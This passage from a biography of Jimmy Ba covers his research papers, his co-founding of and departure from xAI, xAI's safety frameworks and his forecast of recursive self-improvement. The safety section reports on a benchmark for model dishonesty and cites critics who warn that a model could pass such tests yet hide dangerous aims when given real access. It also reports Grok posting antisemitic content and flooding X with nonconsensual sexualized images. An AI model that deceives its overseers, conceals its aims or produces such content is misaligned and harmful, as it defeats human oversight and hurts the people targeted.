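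Lookahead (2019), by Michael Zhang, James Lucas, Hinton and Ba, is much simpler. It saves the parameters, lets another optimizer such as Adam take several steps, and then moves the saved parameters only part of the way to the result. If a parameter starts at 0 and Adam takes it to 10, Lookahead might set it to 5 and start again from there. This reduces some of the back-and-forth movement in training. Most developers still use Adam or AdamW without Lookahead.

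### Mentors and students

All three of Ba's mentors also co-wrote papers with him. He worked with Frey on dropout and later on software that analyses microscope images of cells, and with Salakhutdinov mainly on attention and reinforcement learning. He and Hinton co-wrote three of the listed papers, on layer normalization, fast weights and Lookahead. Grosse, with whom Ba later taught the neural networks course, co-wrote ten, starting in 2015 with a paper on attention that Frey and Salakhutdinov also co-wrote.

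The list doesn't show which of the younger co-authors were Ba's students. In this field a supervisor's name usually comes last, so several papers with Ba's name last are a reasonable clue. Ba probably supervised or co-supervised Harris Chan, Silviu Pitis and Keiran Paster, who were all at Toronto and also worked on the 2022 prompt paper. Paster wrote two earlier papers with Ba and Sheila McIlraith, another Toronto professor, which suggests joint supervision. Hafner listed both the University of Toronto and Google Brain as affiliations on the first Dreamer paper, and he wrote at least five more papers with Ba. He may also have been Ba's student, but he led the Dreamer work and was always its first author.

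### Papers with future co-founders of xAI

Before 2023, Ba had written papers with four of his future xAI co-founders. Of the four, he collaborated longest with Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, then a graduate student at Toronto. In 2017 they applied Kronecker-factored methods to reinforcement learning in "Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation". By 2020 they had moved on to mathematical reasoning, and with Grosse they built a test of how well programs prove inequalities.

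Christian Szegedy, then at Google, worked with Wu, Ba, Grosse and two others on "LIME: Learning Inductive Bias for Primitives of Mathematical Reasoning" (2021). They trained networks on simple artificial reasoning exercises before giving them real mathematics. Szegedy had also helped invent batch normalization.

Guodong Zhang, another Toronto graduate student, worked with Ba and Yuanhao Wang on "On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally" (2020), about training in which one network is adjusted to lower an error and another to raise it. Greg Yang, then at Microsoft, was the last-named author of "High-dimensional asymptotics of feature learning" (2022), which CIFAR lists among Ba's relevant publications. The paper analyzes mathematically how much a network's internal representation improves after a single gradient step. These papers show that Ba already knew four of his future co-founders professionally,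 but they don't show how Musk recruited any of them.

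## Co-founding xAI, leaving it, and his forecast about AI

Elon Musk announced xAI on July 12, 2023, on a website that listed twelve men, including Musk, and stated the company's mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported that most of the twelve had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its AI unit in London. Ba and Guodong Zhang, both former DeepMind interns, came from the University of Toronto, from which Ba took leave.

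Ba was among the best-known recruits because of Adam. The outdated citation count in press profiles seems to come from Metz and McBride, who took it from the networking site ResearchGate. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) still gave the same count nearly three years later.

Musk had helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and later complained that Microsoft effectively controlled it. He wanted xAI to offer an alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training powerful models and incorporated xAI in Nevada. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member, said he looked "a little bit askance" at Musk doing both. xAI did name a safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, which warns of existential dangers from developing AI quickly.

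### Ba's role and the Grok models

xAI's main product is Grok, a chatbot that runs on language models of the same name. xAI introduced it in November 2023 on X, Musk's social network. Grok 3 followed in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. Business Today's *Elon Musk’s xAI sees co-founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell* (2026) calls Ba a core researcher who worked on Grok 3, and cites the broadcaster CNBC for his contribution to Grok 4. Neither credit comes with any detail of what he did, and the same article misdates xAI's founding to 2025.

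Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, wrote that Ba "led research and safety efforts", and according to LatestLY's *xAI Exodus* (2026), he reported directly to Musk. Business Insider reported that he ran a large part of the company until late 2025, but lost oversight of the AI tutors that September and other duties later. The tutors, who label data and rate answers to train Grok, had been xAI's largest division, and the company laid off about 500 of them that same month.

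An organization chart from The Information, last updated on November 23, 2025, fits this account. The publication described Tony Wu and Guodong Zhang, both former co-authors of Ba's from Toronto, as two of the most important figures at xAI and reported that Musk had promoted them that year. Ba may still have had considerable authority, but he was losing teams while they were moving up.

### Safety at xAI

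Ba's exact responsibilities for safety are harder to establish. Norman Mu, who left the company in the same week as Ba, wrote in a farewell post that he had led the safety team through its first official risk framework, its first model cards (a developer's reports on a model's tests and risks) and several rounds of safety training. Mu probably ran the daily work under Ba's supervision, but this is a guess from their titles.

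A risk framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it tests its models for and which results would stop a release. xAI's *RMF Draft* (February 2025) proposed filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, along with benchmarks, including one on practical laboratory virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that benchmark's questions in their own specialities, while the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%, so the danger was not remote. But the draft had "X% (e.g. 15%)" in place of a threshold, and xAI put off choosing the real numbers until a later version.

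That version had not appeared when xAI released Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that the model also came without a system card, a type of report that was by then standard in the industry. That month, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI had to change it.

xAI (2025) published the finished framework on August 20. It covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and this time it had numbers. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects mainly to the number for loss of control. xAI would release a model if its "dishonesty rate" was below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will state things it otherwise treats as false. A model that lied in 49 of 100 tests would pass.

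AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, also argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable system works against the people in charge of it. This is the more serious objection because a stricter limit would not fix it. A model could answer honestly in a short test and still behave dangerously when it has access to real systems and a reason to hide what it is doing.

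xAI soon broke even this policy. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported from the company's own documents that Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model it released shortly after publishing the framework, violated the terms. In September, California's governor signed a law that requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies.

The framework in force when Ba left dates from December 31, 2025. In it, xAI (2025) sorts a model's behavior into three groups: how easily users can abuse the model, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deceiving people, and whether it has skills that are useful for both good and harm. xAI uses this scheme because one skill can affect some dangers much more than others. For example, better hacking makes a rogue AI more dangerous but hardly changes the risk that a terrorist makes a biological weapon.

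*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes two anonymous former employees whose accounts differ sharply from these documents. One said that xAI had let its safety team go and kept little review beyond basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. The other said that Musk wanted the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. They spoke just after a scandal in which Grok had flooded X with nonconsensual sexualized images of real people. These are only two anonymous sources, but the reorganized company's chart, which Musk published, showed no safety team.

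A later lawsuit makes a similar complaint about xAI during Ba's time there. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), engineer Devin Kim says he repeatedly warned his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety. He says the company fired him in September 2025, before he could present his concerns to its leaders. His suit is against xAI, not Ba personally. Field's two sources held Musk responsible and did not blame Ba either.

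### Why he left

Ba announced his exit on X on February 10, 2026 (February 11 in some time zones), a day after Wu. He thanked Musk for "bringing us together on this incredible journey", praised the team and promised to stay close to it as a friend. The closest he came to giving a reason was saying it was "time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a pun on the gradient, the quantity used to work out how to adjust a neural network during training.

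Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) cites a less friendly account from the Financial Times, which reported that Ba resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the models, as Musk pushed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked him about it. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* adds, from the same report, that staff were frustrated with leaders who promised Musk too much, and that Musk was also frustrated and was reviewing the leadership.

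Ba's place in this dispute is unclear. As one of the leaders, he may have promised too much, but he also worked under Musk, who was making the demands. Losing his teams would be a good reason to leave, but it can't explain why Wu, whom Musk had just promoted, left a day earlier. Dissatisfaction with the models would explain both departures better. The week before, Theo Wayt of The Information had reported that Musk was unhappy with Grok's progress, and he expected other senior people to follow.

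Money may have made leaving easier. On February 2, SpaceX had bought xAI in a share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. xAI, which by then owned X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, so the deal gave it a much richer parent. It also gave the founders a stake in a company that planned to sell shares to the public within months, which LatestLY mentions as a possible motive for leaving.

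Musk reorganized the company the same week. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists the company's four new areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the image and video generator Imagine, and Macrohard, a planned software company run by AI agents. Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes him as saying the company had to part with some people to "improve speed of execution", so some of that month's exits were dismissals. But Reuters described Ba's as a resignation, and his own post reads like one.

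Ba was the sixth of the twelve founders to leave. Zhang announced his exit on March 12, and Musk wrote the same day that xAI "was not built right first time around", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), and Ross Nordeen left later that month, which left Musk as the only remaining founder. In May, Musk announced that xAI would become SpaceX's AI division instead of a separate company.

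Several of the others have started companies. In November, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Zhang, Kroiss and Zihang Dai had founded a forecasting company with $100 million of Zhang's own money. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's former chief engineer, raised $1.1 billion for his start-up River AI in August. Ba seems not to have announced a company or a new job, and the university still listed him as a professor the month after he left xAI.

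### What he predicted

Ba also made predictions about AI in his farewell post. He wrote that recursive self-improvement loops would "likely go live" within twelve months, by February 2027, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). He also predicted hundredfold productivity and thought 2026 would probably be the "most consequential" year for the future of the human species. He described xAI's mission as pushing humanity "up the Kardashev tech tree", a reference to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they can use, from that of a planet to that of a galaxy.

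Business Insider's *Jimmy Ba, founding member of Elon Musk's xAI, redefines AI* (2024) quotes a 2020 TEDx talk in which he was much vaguer about timing. He expected that machines would "one day" learn as people do and understand human values, and he said technology had to take account of ethics, privacy and fairness.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. This research involves picking a question, designing an experiment, writing and running the code, interpreting the result and using it to train the next model. On a weak reading of the forecast, AI does enough of this to speed up work on its successors, while people choose the direction and check the results. On a strong reading, AI does all of it. "Go live", a programmer's phrase for putting software into service, is consistent with both readings.

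Ba had led research at a large AI company, so he knew more than most forecasters about what such systems could do. But xAI was a poor place to see the most advanced work of this kind. A month after Ba's post, Musk admitted that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### How the forecast looks in December 2026

Ba was right on the weak reading of his forecast. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of its programming agent, Claude Code. Engineers mostly direct and review. The prediction was also fairly safe, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were already well established when Ba posted it.

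Hundredfold productivity is still far off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because writing more code doesn't necessarily mean writing better code.

If AI made coding a hundred times faster, it would speed up research as a whole by less than that. Suppose a researcher spends half the working week writing code. If AI makes the coding 100 times faster and nothing else changes, the week's work takes 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505 of a week, so the researcher gets about twice as much done. For a hundredfold gain overall, AI would have to speed up nearly every part of the job, including deciding what to try.

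Under the strong reading, AI would have to do every part of the job without people. That had not happened at Anthropic by mid-2026, when its engineers were still directing Claude and reviewing its code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company wrote that the trend points toward AI systems that "design and refine themselves".

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so outsiders could learn of a breakthrough some months late. But Ba's deadline is only about two months away.

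Others who take the strong version seriously have allowed more time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research without human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, nearly two years later than Ba's date. By this Clark meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, by akiranin, discusses the essay in which Clark made the estimate.
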